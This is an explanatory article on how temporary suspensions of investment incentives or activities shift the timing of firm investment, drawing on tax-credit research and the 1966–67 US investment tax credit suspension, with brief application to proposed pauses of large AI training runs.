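# How temporary suspensions shift the timing of investment, from tax credits to AI training runs

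## Why a temporary suspension changes when firms invest

A temporary suspension is a period, with a planned end, in which a government withdraws an investment incentive, taxes investment or forbids an activity. Governments have suspended tax breaks and taxed new plant to cool an overheating economy, and have stopped an industry's work after an accident. Firms that see a suspension coming can bring spending forward by ordering, buying or starting something earlier than planned, so a suspension meant to slow investment may first cause a boom. Once the suspension has begun, firms can hold back new orders because they expect waiting to be cheaper (an order freeze). After it has formally ended, they may still take months or years to resume (a delayed restart). A suspension can therefore greatly change how much firms invest in each quarter, even if total investment over a decade barely changes.

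The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because some proposals would pause the largest AI training runs. Developers might rush to start runs before a pause, or stop ordering chips and data centers, and training might resume slowly or very quickly afterward. Most evidence on such reactions comes from other industries, and most of the theory comes from the economics of investment taxes.

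### Three kinds of suspension

Suspending an investment incentive makes capital goods temporarily more expensive. An investment tax credit, for instance, lets a firm subtract a percentage of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The United States adopted one in 1962 as a permanent subsidy and suspended it in 1966–67 to fight inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Using Business Tax Cuts to Stimulate the Economy* (2013). A firm that needs a machine badly enough can still buy it while a 7 percent credit is suspended, but it effectively pays 7 cents more on each dollar of the price.

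A temporary levy on investment, like the suspension of a tax credit, makes capital goods more expensive for a limited time, so firms have much the same incentive to buy before or after that period. But a levy affects more firms, because it also applies to companies that are losing money, whereas a credit helps only companies with a tax bill to set it against, now or later.

Forbidding an activity is different, because a firm cannot avoid a ban by paying more. A ban also usually applies to the use of an asset, not its purchase. A government may forbid drilling, for example, but still let firms buy rigs. The effect on investment then depends on what the asset could earn during the ban. If it has another profitable use, firms may keep buying it. If it has none, the owner pays interest every month while the asset ages and earns nothing. Before a ban begins, firms try to bring forward the activity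 itself, along with any equipment it needs.

### Orders, deadlines and exemptions

When a firm invests, it places an order, pays (often in stages), takes delivery and puts the asset to use. The lead time from order to use may be weeks for an office computer and years for a power plant. Orders can react to a suspension within days, but spending responds slowly because suppliers are still working through existing contracts. Someone who looks only at spending may therefore conclude that a suspension had no effect, and then see a slump after it has ended.

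When firms invest depends largely on which of these dates the law uses. *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (House and Shapiro, 2008) studies bonus depreciation, a US tax break in force from 2002 to 2004. Firms normally deduct the price of equipment from their taxable income over several years. The break let them deduct 30 percent of the price immediately, and 50 percent from 2003. To qualify, a firm had to have the asset in service before January 1, 2005. A project that took more than a year to build therefore effectively had to start before 2004, which gave firms a reason to start early. Congress allowed up to a year longer for certain equipment that is slow to produce.

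The notice period is the time between the announcement of a suspension and the date it takes effect. It determines how long firms have to rush to invest beforehand, and with no notice they have no time to do so. When an incentive is about to begin, firms do the opposite and put off purchases until it starts. Congress passed the 2002 tax break in March of that year but backdated it to September 11, 2001, so that firms would not wait for the vote before buying.

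A grandfathering rule exempts projects that a firm ordered, contracted or began before a set date. It protects firms that had committed in good faith, but it also makes the deadline much easier to meet, because signing a contract takes days and delivery takes months. Firms can then secure an exemption even at short notice, and a firm unsure of its needs has some reason to order too much and cancel later.

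An AI suspension would forbid training runs. A training run is one continuous use of compute to produce or improve a model. Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation these do. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Running the finished model, for example to answer customers, is called inference. Many of the same chips can do both training and inference, so a developer could keep using them for inference during a training pause. It might also end the pause with more chips than it had at the start. This is the worry behind the term "compute overhang", which means compute that accumulates under a restriction on training and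 could allow unusually fast progress afterwards.

### How far ahead it pays to buy

Suppose a 7 percent tax credit is about to lapse. A firm will need a new machine some months after the lapse, and if it buys now the machine will stand idle until then. Buying early saves 7 percent of the price. It costs the interest on the money, say 6 percent a year, and the value the machine loses while it waits, say 10 percent a year. Holding the machine therefore costs 16 percent a year, and the saving covers 7/16 of a year, or about 5 months. In general,

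$$\text{months ahead} \approx 12 \times \frac{\text{saving}}{\text{interest} + \text{depreciation}}$$

with everything in percent of the price. (Compounding changes the answer by a couple of weeks at most.) Depreciation here means the true yearly loss of value, whatever schedule the tax code uses, and it differs enormously between assets. House and Shapiro list 2.5 percent a year for office buildings, 10.7 percent for general industrial equipment and 30 percent for computers. The table uses round figures close to these, with a guess of 34 percent for an AI chip that better chips soon overtake.

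| Asset | Loss of value per year | Cost of holding it for a year | How far ahead a 7 percent saving justifies buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 2% | 8% | about 10.5 months |
| Machine | 10% | 16% | about 5 months |
| Computer | 30% | 36% | a little over 2 months |
| Fast-aging AI chip | 34% | 40% | about 2 months |

These upper limits assume that the asset earns nothing in the meantime. If the machine earns something from the day it arrives, the firm can buy even earlier and still come out ahead. A firm that is short of cash will not buy as early, because its money costs more than 6 percent. Cohen and Cummins (2006), in *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Effects of Temporary Partial Expensing*, cite a survey in which large corporations discounted their future depreciation deductions at a median rate of 15 percent. At that rate, the limit for the machine falls from 5 months to less than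 3 and a half.

A firm that postpones buying a machine until a suspension ends gives up what the machine would have earned but saves the interest and depreciation. If those savings come to 16 percent of the machine's price each year and the machine would earn 30 percent, waiting costs 14 percent a year, so it is worth waiting up to 6 months for a 7 percent credit to return. If the machine would earn only slightly more than 16 percent, waiting costs almost nothing, and the firm will wait a long time. The same is true of assets that lose value quickly. A chip that loses a third of its value each year is a poor thing to stockpile before a suspension, but a firm loses little by postponing the purchase if the chip would barely cover its costs. A small increase in purchases before a suspension therefore does not imply a small drop during it.

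### Why demand shifts so easily, and what limits the shift

The 5-month limit applies to one firm that can buy as many machines as it likes at a fixed price. If every firm tries to buy 5 months' worth of machines in the last week of the credit, the makers cannot deliver them. House and Shapiro's theory covers the whole market, where prices and queues respond to demand.

They start from the value of owning one more unit of capital, which for a long-lived asset comes almost entirely from years that a short-lived tax change will not touch. *Tax Incentives Raised Business Investment* (2007), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of their work, gives the example of a machine that produces essentially the same amount over twenty years whether a firm installs it in late December or early January. If a subsidy expires at the end of December, the firm has a strong reason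 to install the machine before then. Buyers hardly care about the date itself, so they move their purchases to whenever the price is lower. In economic terms, demand for long-lived capital is almost infinitely elastic over time.

In the simplest version of the model, call the value of an extra unit $q$, the cost of obtaining it before the subsidy $p$, and the subsidy, as a share of that cost, $s$. Firms buy up to the point where

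$$p\,(1-s) = q$$

Since a temporary subsidy leaves $q$ almost unchanged, $p$ must rise until it absorbs the whole subsidy. This cost includes more than the supplier's price. It also covers the disruption inside a firm that installs too much at once. How much investment rises depends on how steeply $p$ climbs as firms buy more, and the model describes that by a supply elasticity $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi), the percentage by which investment rises when $p$ rises by 1 percent:

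$$\text{percentage change in investment} \approx \xi \times \frac{\text{change in } s}{1-s}$$

Firms want to shift investment in response to a temporary subsidy, but how much they shift depends on supply. A subsidy worth 1 percent of the after-tax price raises investment by 1 percent if the elasticity of supply is 1, and by 10 percent if it is 10. If suppliers cannot expand at all, investment does not change, and they receive the subsidy as a higher price.

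House and Shapiro argue that a temporary subsidy on long-lived goods must raise their cost by the full amount of the subsidy, whether supply is tight or loose, so economists can judge how tight supply is only from quantities. This undercuts a common reading of price data. The economist Austan Goolsbee, for example, had concluded that supply was tight because equipment prices rose by roughly 70 percent of the value of US investment subsidies.

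These results are exact only for a very brief policy or an asset that never wears out, and House and Shapiro calculated how far off they are in other cases. With a supply elasticity of 10 and a one-year subsidy, the cost of an asset that depreciates by 2 percent a year rises by 95 percent of the subsidy. The figure is 84 percent at 10 percent depreciation and 67 percent at 25 percent. If the subsidy lasts only six months, the figure at 25 percent depreciation rises to 81 percent. The timing of investment is therefore less flexible for something like a computer than for a pipeline, but still fairly flexible if the policy is short.

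The reason is the size of the stock relative to yearly purchases. The percentage change in the stock equals the depreciation rate times the percentage change in investment, according to a rule of thumb from the same paper. A year without new offices would leave the stock of offices about 2.5 percent smaller than otherwise, which few tenants would notice. But a year without new computers would leave the stock of computers about 30 percent smaller, so firms would feel the shortage well before the year ended and have a large gap to fill afterwards.

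Economic models differ on what happens to investment just after the deadline. In House and Shapiro's approximation, investment returns to normal when a temporary subsidy ends, because firms have moved purchases forward from so many future years that no single year shows a visible dip. Cohen and Cummins describe other models, by the economists Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd, in which the path depends on what is costly to change. If it is costly to change the stock of capital quickly, investment jumps when the subsidy starts, speeds up again just before it ends and then plunges. If it is costly to change the pace of investment, because planning and building take time, spending follows a smooth hump that peaks about a year before the deadline. The second pattern seems more plausible for large construction projects, and anyone looking for a last-minute spike could easily miss it.

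### The test on US bonus depreciation

Bonus depreciation let firms deduct the same total sooner, and a deduction today is worth more than the same deduction in ten years. The benefit was small for equipment that firms could already write off quickly. House and Shapiro calculate that, at 5 percent interest, the 50 percent bonus was worth 1.26 percent of the after-tax price of an asset with a five-year write-off, such as a computer, and 4.78 percent for one with a twenty-year write-off, such as a farm building or railroad structure. Assets with a write-off period longer than twenty years, which include offices and warehouses, did not qualify.

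That pattern can be tested without relying on the state of the economy. If the theory is right, investment should jump most in assets just inside the twenty-year line, less in equipment that is written off quickly, and not at all in assets just beyond the line. House and Shapiro took quarterly data on 36 types of capital, fitted a forecasting equation to each for 1965–2000, and projected investment for 2001–06 as if the tax break had never existed. They then compared the forecast errors with the size of the tax gain and found the expected pattern. Their estimates of the supply elasticity run from roughly 6 to 14, depending on how they control for general economic conditions. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the 50 percent bonus, while it lasted, raised investment in twenty-year assets by between 29 and 67 percent in response to a price cut of less than 5 percent.

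They found no sign of higher prices for the favored assets, but this is weak evidence that prices didn't rise. The theory predicted a rise of at most 5 percent, and the price forecasts for individual asset types were typically off by 10 to 20 percent, so the data couldn't rule out either the full predicted rise or no rise. The extra cost may also have taken the form of disruption inside the buying firms, which price indexes don't measure.

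The timing evidence is also mixed. Investment in the favored assets began to pull ahead in the last quarter of 2001, before the law passed, when the House of Representatives had already voted for the tax break and the press treated it as certain. So firms act on a rule they expect. But investment showed no clear change when the break ended on schedule. Long construction times and a separate tax break for small businesses make this result hard to interpret. In a January 2004 survey, 62 percent of business economists also expected Congress to extend the break, and firms rush less to meet a deadline that most people expect to slip. House and Shapiro argue, however, that any real chance of expiry still gave firms a strong incentive to invest before the deadline.

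Zwick and Mahon (2016), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, tested the same tax break with much better data, using the tax returns of more than 120,000 firms from both the first episode and a second that began in 2008. They compared industries that mostly buy long-lived equipment, and so gained most, with those that mostly buy short-lived equipment. They estimate that the tax break raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent in 2001–04 and by 16.9 percent in 2008–10. A more cautious calculation, which counts only the difference from the industries that gained least, gives 3.9 and 6.0 percent. Spending on buildings, which did not qualify, showed no measurable effect, as expected if the tax break caused the increase in eligible investment.

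Their other results complicate the theory. Small firms responded 95 percent more strongly than big ones. Firms with no taxable income in the current year, which would benefit only later, showed no measurable response. For a firm that buys $1 million of computers, the 50 percent bonus raises the first-year tax saving from $70,000 to $210,000, but the gain over the computers' whole life, discounted at 7 percent, is only $20,000. Many firms evidently responded to the extra $140,000 in the first year rather than to the $20,000 gain that a textbook calculation would use. Incentives that provide cash immediately may therefore move more spending than their discounted value implies.

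It is harder to establish whether the bonus changed the timing of investment or increased the total. Zwick and Mahon looked for a drop in investment two years after an incentive and found a small one that they could not distinguish from zero. They interpret this as limited shifting and contrast it with a US subsidy program for new cars, where earlier research had found that lower sales soon offset the extra purchases. But in House and Shapiro's theory, the drop is spread over many years, so it would barely show up in a two-year test. Cars also wear out faster than most of the equipment that gained from the bonus, so a drop caused by shifted purchases would appear sooner for cars.

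### Why other studies found less

Cohen and Cummins (2006) studied the same first episode and concluded that its effect was very limited, if any. They compared equipment written off over five years or less with equipment written off over seven years or more. The slower class should have gained more, but in their monthly shipments data its growth rate rose by about 10 percentage points after the more generous law of 2003, compared with 18 points for the quicker class. The slower class did fall much more steeply in the first three months after expiry, as theory predicts, but that result depended on which months they counted, and most of their statistical tests showed no reliable effect.

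They also had reasons to expect a small effect. The tax break lowered the yearly cost of using seven-year equipment by only about 3 percent. They calculated that this reduction jumped to about 18 percent just before the deadline, because a buyer at that point also gains from owning something whose after-tax price is about to rise. If firms were paying attention, investment should have boomed in late 2004. But in a survey in early 2005, nearly two-thirds of 115 respondents said the tax break had no effect on the timing of their spending, about a quarter said it had sped up spending marginally, and fewer than a tenth said it had done so significantly. Tax returns for 2003 show that firms claimed the tax break on only about 55 percent of qualifying investment.

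House and Shapiro reply that the comparison had little statistical power. Most equipment falls in the five-year and seven-year classes, so Cohen and Cummins were mainly comparing those two, and neither gained much (1.26 against 1.77 percent). The fifteen-year and twenty-year assets gained far more, but they were included in the slower group. House and Shapiro also object that a 2003 start date comes long after firms had begun to react. When Cohen and Cummins also tried 2002, the effect generally had the predicted sign, but the estimates were still too imprecise to be strong evidence.

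Zwick and Mahon add that earlier research on investment taxes relied on large listed companies. The biggest firms in their own data respond about as weakly as those older studies found. The strong responses come from small and medium-sized firms, which the older data did not cover. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the evidence in 2013, before their paper, and sided with the skeptics, writing that it was "very hard to find good empirical evidence" that a temporary subsidy works like a temporary sale.

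Evidence from tax returns has since made a large response look likely for long-lived equipment. The bonus depreciation episodes provide little evidence either way about computers and other equipment that is written off quickly, because the incentive was so small. They also involved price changes of only a few percent, so an elasticity estimated from them may be badly wrong for a steep levy. It can't be applied directly to a ban, because a ban doesn't specify a price change.

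### Waiting because the rules are uncertain

So far the firm has known the rules and the dates. When it doesn't, it has a second reason to wait, unrelated to the price of the machine. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1991) explains that this reason arises because most investment is largely irreversible, since a firm cannot get its money back out of a half-built plant, and because most investment can be delayed while the firm learns more. Under the rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

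For example, a firm is deciding whether to build a $100 million plant now or wait six months, when a government will either end a suspension or extend it. The firm thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. The plant will be worth $130 million if the suspension ends and $90 million if it is extended, so building today has an expected profit of $10 million. If the firm waits, it will build only if the suspension ends. That gives it a 50 percent chance of a $30 million profit, worth about $14.6 million today at 6 percent annual interest. Waiting is therefore better unless six months of lost business would cost the firm more than the $4.6 million difference. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from avoiding the $10 million loss if the suspension is extended. Making the plant worth more if the suspension ends would raise the value of building today and the value of waiting by about the same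 amount, so it would barely change the firm's incentive to wait.

Simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) imply that, under ordinary assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until a project is worth twice what it costs. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit later turned this work into a standard textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Bernanke (1983), the published version of the earlier paper, used the value of waiting to explain slumps. When an event's long-run effects are unclear, every firm gains more from waiting at the same time, so investment falls across the economy until those effects become clearer, even if no project has yet become less profitable.

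Uncertainty about taxes need not delay investment, as Hassett and Metcalf (1999) showed in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*. The usual models assume prices that move a little every day, whereas tax rules stay the same for years and then change suddenly. In a model with sudden changes, expecting the rules to change can reduce the gain from waiting, and firms may invest sooner as policy becomes less certain. The 1994 version, also by Hassett and Metcalf, stated that uncertainty about prices slows investment and uncertainty about taxes has the opposite effect. If a credit exists today but might be withdrawn tomorrow, a firm that waits for more information risks losing the credit.

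Uncertainty about a suspension can therefore speed up investment at first and delay it once the suspension is under way. Before it starts, the favorable rules are still in force and firms fear losing them, so talk of a suspension can set off purchases even if no law ever passes. After it starts, firms hope the favorable rules will return, so waiting becomes more valuable. If firms don't fully believe the end date, they cannot plan around it, and each rumor of an extension or an early end gives them a new reason to hold back an order for another month.

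Firms wait longer when they could recover less of their investment. A foundation poured for one plant, for example, is worth very little to anyone else. A developer has less reason to wait before buying a chip that it can resell, rent out or switch from training to inference.

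## The US suspension of the investment tax credit, 1966–67

In October 1966 the United States suspended its 7 percent investment tax credit so that firms would put off buying machinery. The suspension was supposed to last until December 31, 1967, but President Lyndon Johnson asked for the credit back much sooner, and Congress ended the suspension as of March 9. The episode is useful because lawmakers wrote down how they wanted firms to react, and the machine makers' trade association explained beforehand why it expected the plan to fail.

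### The boom and the start date

By 1966 the Vietnam War had added military orders to a long civilian boom. Unemployment was 3.9 percent and factories were running at 93 percent of capacity, according to the Senate Finance Committee's report on the suspension bill, *Suspensions of Investment Credit and Accelerated Depreciation* (1966). Businesses planned to spend 17 percent more on plant and equipment than in 1965. Machine makers could not keep up, so new orders mostly lengthened the queue, and by July the backlog for metal-cutting machine tools was more than ten months. Interest rates were at their highest in decades and had sharply reduced home building, but firms kept borrowing and investing.

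On September 8 Johnson asked Congress to suspend the credit, along with accelerated depreciation on buildings, which let owners deduct more of a building's cost in its early years. The full credit applied to equipment that would last eight years or more. Shorter-lived equipment qualified for a third or two-thirds of the credit, and most public utility equipment qualified for 3 percent. The committee calculated that losing the credit would raise the cost of equipment by 2.4 to 7.5 percent.

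The House of Representatives chose to start the suspension on September 9, the day after Johnson's message, which gave firms no notice. It passed the bill on September 30 by 221 votes to 118, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Senate Finance Committee objected to a retroactive start and moved the date to October 10, the day it began work on the bill. The House accepted the change, and the suspension became law on November 8.

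The later date meant that a firm could keep the credit on anything it had ordered under a binding contract by October 9, including orders placed in the month after Johnson's message. But firms did not know this when they placed those orders. Until October the bill's cutoff was September 9, so a firm that ordered a machine on September 20 would get the credit only if senators moved the date later. A firm that needed the machine anyway risked little by ordering it. Firms that held back, as the president had asked, missed a month in which they could have ordered with the credit.

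The Machinery and Allied Products Institute (MAPI), which represented makers of capital goods, had asked for the suspension to start later, either when Johnson signed the bill or when the two chambers agreed on it. Its statement appears in the Senate Finance Committee's hearings, also published as *Suspensions of Investment Credit and Accelerated Depreciation* (1966). MAPI accepted that the date must not invite firms to rush in orders "to get under the qualification wire". Starting at signing would have given firms two months' public notice.

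The monthly figures show little sign of a rush in September. Machinery orders rose 2 percent from August and stayed below their July level. Orders for all durable goods jumped 7 percent and fell back over the next two months, but that category also includes cars and military equipment. Some firms may have acted earlier, since Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and others had called for a suspension early in 1966. Machinery orders rose 7 percent in July, but one month's increase is weak evidence of early buying.

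### A rule that rewarded waiting

The law denied the credit to what it called "suspension period property". To find out whether a machine fell into this category, a firm had to answer these questions:

1. Did it have a binding contract for the machine on October 9, 1966, or had it already begun building the machine itself? If so, it kept the credit, whenever the machine arrived.
2. If not, did it receive the machine, or begin building it, during the suspension? If so, it lost the credit.
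3. If the machine arrived later, did the firm order it during the suspension? If so, it also lost the credit, even if delivery came long after the suspension had ended.

There were exceptions, including one for the first $20,000 of each firm's purchases and another for pollution control equipment.

The most important rule denied the credit for machines ordered during the suspension, even if they were delivered after it ended. If a machine took ten months to deliver, a firm that ordered it in December 1967 would receive it in October 1968, when the credit was back in force, but would get no credit. A firm that ordered it in January 1968 would receive it in November and save 7 percent. The Senate Finance Committee chose this rule because machine makers plan their production around orders, and if only deliveries had counted, firms could have kept ordering machines that would arrive in 1968.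 The committee wrote that the bill gave businesses "a strong inducement to defer investment projects".

The incentive to defer purchases was weak at first and would have grown as the credit's return approached. In October 1966 the return was almost 15 months away, so the 7 percent saving from waiting was worth a little under 6 percent of the price per year. At that rate, waiting was worthwhile only for machines that would barely cover their interest and depreciation. By October 1967 the wait would have been three months and the saving equivalent to 28 percent a year, enough to make waiting worthwhile for most equipment. The order freeze should therefore have been deepest at the end of 1967. Senator John Williams of Delaware had warned that the fixed end date would leave a gap in purchases just before it, and suggested that the law set no date, but the committee valued the fixed date because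 it gave firms a stronger reason to defer.

The suspension's end date was also not firm. Both the committee and the administration said they would end the suspension early if inflation eased, and Johnson repeated the promise in *Statement by the President Upon Signing Bill Suspending the Investment Tax Credit*. A firm in late 1966 could therefore hope that a short wait would be enough, which made waiting more attractive than the official end date alone would have made it.

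### The lead-time objection

MAPI's main argument was that the suspension would reduce capital spending too late. The Treasury itself estimated that credit-eligible equipment took 9 to 12 months on average from order to completion, and MAPI knew of cases that took two years. Fairness required Congress to exempt existing contracts. Machine makers would then spend most of 1967 filling exempt orders, so MAPI thought it unlikely that capital spending would fall much before the end of that year. By then the economy might need stimulus instead. The drop in orders would still be reaching the factories when the credit returned, and could deepen a recession.

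MAPI also argued that the exemption would discourage firms from canceling orders. Order books normally contain some orders that buyers will cancel, including duplicates placed with several suppliers. Once the suspension began, a firm that canceled an exempt order could not replace it without losing the credit, so hardly any firms would cancel. This would make existing backlogs "100-percent solid" when the government wanted them to shrink.

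MAPI's members sold the machines in question, so it had reason to oppose the bill. But a survey by the National Industrial Conference Board, a business research group, supported much of its case. Manufacturers expected the suspension to have a modest effect on orders in 1966 and to lower their capital spending by no more than about 3 percent in the second half of 1967. Many said a year and a half was too short to change much, because they had to finish programs already under way. The board also expected orders to weaken toward the end of 1967 as firms waited for the credit to return, which could leave spending sluggish in 1968.

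The committee answered that orders, unlike spending, could change immediately. If orders fell, machine makers would cut overtime and buy fewer materials well before deliveries declined.

### What happened to orders and spending

*Restoration of Investment Credit and the Allowance of Accelerated Depreciation* (1967), the Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill to restore the credit, gives seasonally adjusted monthly figures for machinery and equipment.

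| Month | New orders ($ billion) | Unfilled orders ($ billion) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1966 | 4.75 | 18.1 | |
| July | 5.09 | 18.7 | |
| August | 4.81 | 19.0 | |
| September | 4.91 | 19.3 | Johnson asks for a suspension |
| October | 4.82 | 19.5 | Suspension begins |
| November | 4.65 | 19.6 | Suspension becomes law |
| December | 4.60 | 19.6 | |
| January 1967 | 4.56 | 19.5 | |

New orders turned down at about the time the suspension began. They fell every month from October to January, by 7 percent in all. They had peaked in July, before Johnson's request, and about half of the decline from that peak came in August. But July may have been an unusual month, so quarterly averages are a fairer guide. Orders averaged $4.94 billion a month in the third quarter and $4.69 billion in the fourth, a fall of 5 percent.

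Spending hardly changed. Businesses spent at an annual rate of $61.3 billion on plant and equipment in the third quarter of 1966 and $62.8 billion in the fourth, when the suspension was in force. They planned to spend $62.6 billion and $62.3 billion in the next two quarters. The backlog of machinery orders began to shrink only in January 1967, and equipment production first fell in February, shortly before the government changed course. MAPI was therefore right about spending, and the committee had some grounds for its claim about orders.

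### Did the suspension cause the fall?

Johnson (1967) declared in *Special Message to the Congress Recommending Reinstatement of the Investment Tax Credit* that the suspension had achieved its purpose. Besides the fall in orders, he pointed to lower interest rates, a recovery in home building and slower growth in imports of capital equipment. He also noted that businesses expected to increase their investment spending by less than 4 percent in 1967, after increases of 16 and 17 percent in the previous two years.

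The best evidence of the suspension's own effect is a government survey that the White House released in February 1967. Firms reported investment cuts due to the suspension totaling $0.33 billion for 1966 and $2.28 billion for 1967. Without these cuts, investment would have grown by about 7 percent in 1967 instead of 3.9 percent. Growth had been 16.7 percent in 1966, so by firms' own account the suspension caused roughly a quarter of the slowdown. Their answers are imprecise and omit indirect effects, such as a machine maker cutting investment because customers had stopped ordering, but they still imply that other causes were responsible for much of the slowdown.

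Tight money is the most obvious of these causes. Interest rates had climbed through the summer, and firms that had kept investing despite them may have begun to cut back. The economy was also slowing. MAPI had told the senators in October that machine tool orders fell in both July and August, and that the thousand largest manufacturers expected to approve less capital spending in the second half of 1966 than in the first. Firms also lowered their investment plans after the suspension had become law. In surveys in November 1966, they planned to spend 6.6 percent more in the second quarter of 1967 than a year earlier. By February they planned to spend only 3.6 percent more, although the tax rules had not changed in between.

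The other official evidence is even weaker. Imports of capital equipment had grown by an average of 13 percent a quarter since the start of 1965, but grew by only 4 percent in the last quarter of 1966. Many of the goods that arrived then had been ordered before the suspension, so the suspension can explain only part of the change. Interest rates fell partly because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began to ease credit in November. The suspension may have helped by reducing the demand for loans, but the two policies came too close together to separate their effects.

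Differences between industries suggest that the suspension had some effect. Public utilities, which mostly stood to lose a 3 percent credit, reported cuts of about half a percent of their planned spending for 1967. Manufacturers reported cuts of about 3 percent, and transportation companies 6 or 7 percent. Railroads, which had lost the credit on freight cars after Congress dropped a proposed exemption, planned to invest 25 percent less than in 1966. This is roughly what would happen if firms were responding to the loss of the credit, although utilities' cuts could also have been small because they build large projects that are hard to interrupt.

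Small firms reacted most. William McChesney Martin, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified in the Senate Finance Committee's *Restoration of Investment Credit and Accelerated Depreciation* (1967) that companies with assets under $5 million made most of the reported cuts in manufacturing and commerce. Yet in 1966 Congress had meant the $20,000 exemption to shield small businesses and thought that large ones were driving the boom. Zwick and Mahon later used tax returns from the 2000s and found the same tendency for small firms to react most.

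Martin had missed the Federal Reserve Board's decision to support the suspension but said he would probably have gone along with it. By March 1967 he thought private business might have already begun to level off in late summer, and he told senators that the credit was "not a very effective countercyclical device". The evidence is consistent with the suspension modestly reducing orders, which would probably have weakened anyway.

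### Ending the suspension early

The restoration surprised those who had relied on the Treasury's earlier testimony. In March, Williams reminded Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler that about three weeks earlier Fowler had told the committee there were no plans to restore the credit before January 1968. Fowler replied that the new survey of investment plans had changed the situation. A firm that had postponed an order until 1968 because of his February testimony could now get the credit at once.

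Officials feared that firms would hold back orders while Congress decided. Johnson urged prompt action to remove uncertainty, and Fowler warned that delay could harm the economy. Martin feared that if the credit's return stayed set for January, there would be an "air pocket" in equipment orders later in 1967, as businesses delayed purchases until they knew what would happen to the legislation.

Congress then took three months to complete the bill, H.R. 6950. The House passed it on March 16, but a quarrel over public money for presidential campaigns delayed it in the Senate. By Voteview's count, the Senate voted 48 to 42 in April to attach a repeal of the campaign fund and 93 to 1 on May 9 to pass the bill. Johnson signed it on June 13.

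Every version of the bill ended the suspension on March 9, which limited the damage from the delay. A firm that ordered a machine on March 20 would receive the credit under any version, so it had reason to wait only if it doubted that the bill would pass. Firms that had ordered during the suspension faced more uncertainty, because the House and Senate disagreed about how to treat them.

The House wanted to deny the credit only on equipment delivered by March 9, so a firm that had ordered a machine in November and was still waiting for it would get the credit after all. The Senate Finance Committee wanted to keep the original rule, under which the November order lost the credit permanently. It argued that the House bill was unfair to firms that had put off orders, as the law intended. These firms had given up their places in the suppliers' queues, while firms that had ignored the suspension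 would receive their machines first and get the credit too. The committee also warned that businesses might conclude they could ignore the next suspension. To stop firms from canceling and reordering to get the credit, it stated that a new order for much the same product from the same supplier, placed soon after the cancellation, would count as the old one.

*Restoration of Investment Credit and the Allowance of Accelerated Depreciation* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1967) describes the compromise, under which equipment ordered during the suspension lost the credit only if it arrived before May 24, 1967.

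| Order placed | Delivery | Original law | House bill | Senate bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 20, 1966, by binding contract | February 1967 | Credit | Credit | Credit | Credit |
| November 1966 | February 1967 | None | None | None | None |
| November 1966 | April 1967 | None | Credit | None | None |
| November 1966 | August 1967 | None | Credit | None | Credit |
| March 20, 1967 | December 1967 | None | Credit | Credit | Credit |

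Because lead times were 9 to 12 months, this settled most of the argument in the House's favor. A machine ordered on the first day of the suspension and delivered nine months later would arrive in July 1967 and qualify for the full credit. The firms that lost the credit were mainly those buying goods with short lead times. For typical heavy equipment, ignoring the suspension turned out to be the better choice, because a firm that waited got the same 7 percent but received its machine months later.

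### What the econometric studies added

Economists soon tried to measure the credit's effect with statistical models, many of them collected in *Tax Incentives and Capital Spending* (1971), a Brookings Institution volume edited by Gary Fromm. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson developed the best known approach. They calculated the yearly cost of using a machine, including interest, depreciation and taxes, and assumed that the amount of capital a firm wants is inversely proportional to this cost. The firm then invests gradually to reach that amount. In such a model, losing a 7 percent credit reduces investment considerably, but much of the effect of a five-month suspension comes after it has ended. Robert Eisner objected that Hall and Jorgenson had assumed the strong response to cost instead of estimating it.

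In his chapter, Charles Bischoff assumed that firms could react at different speeds to different changes. A firm can choose how much machinery to use per worker when it designs a plant, but can't easily change it later. Bischoff accordingly found that investment responds more slowly to the cost of capital than to sales. Robert Coen, who let the speed of adjustment depend on a firm's cash flow, attributed less investment to tax incentives than Hall and Jorgenson did. The studies disagreed about how much the credit mattered in the long run. Slow adjustment of either kind supports MAPI's view that a short suspension would affect spending late.

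But models of this kind generally assumed that firms expected each tax rule to last. They could estimate the effect of removing a credit, after the usual delays. They had no term for a firm that postpones an order because the credit will return in January, which was the reaction Congress wanted.

### Repeal in 1969 and return in 1971

In the March 1967 hearings, Williams asked Fowler whether firms would now rush to buy before the government changed its mind again. Fowler did not expect a rush. He said he would support another suspension only in circumstances as unusual as those of 1966, which he thought very unlikely to recur.

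Two years later inflation was rising again, and President Richard Nixon asked Congress to abolish the credit. The repeal bill was before the Senate by July 1969, when the Senate Finance Committee held the hearings published as *Proposed Extension of the Surcharge and Repeal of the Investment Tax Credit* (1969). In December senators voted 48 to 41 to keep a credit on up to $20,000 of investment a year, according to Voteview, but the final law did not include it. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 denied the credit on equipment ordered after April 18, 1969, with an exemption for binding contracts. That date was a few days before Nixon's request, so this time firms did not have a month's grace to place orders.

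The repeal was meant to be permanent but lasted about two years. In August 1971, after unemployment had risen, Nixon proposed a new version of the credit, called the "job development credit", and Congress restored the 7 percent rate that December. The new credit covered equipment ordered after March 31, 1971, or delivered after August 15, the day of Nixon's announcement. Because the credit was backdated, firms had little reason to stop buying while Congress debated.

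Between 1962 and 1971, Congress introduced the credit, suspended it, restored it, repealed it and brought it back. Both times, it removed the credit during a boom and restored it when the economy weakened. A firm planning a factory in 1972 had good reason to doubt that the current rule would last.

### Why expectations of the next change matter

Robert Lucas used this problem as a main example in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He considered an investment credit that switches on and off with probabilities that firms know, and argued that models like Hall and Jorgenson's would give wrong estimates of its effects. Firms can respond very differently to the same 7 percent credit depending on how long they expect it to last. An equation fitted to years when firms thought the credit was permanent therefore cannot predict how they will respond when it becomes temporary.

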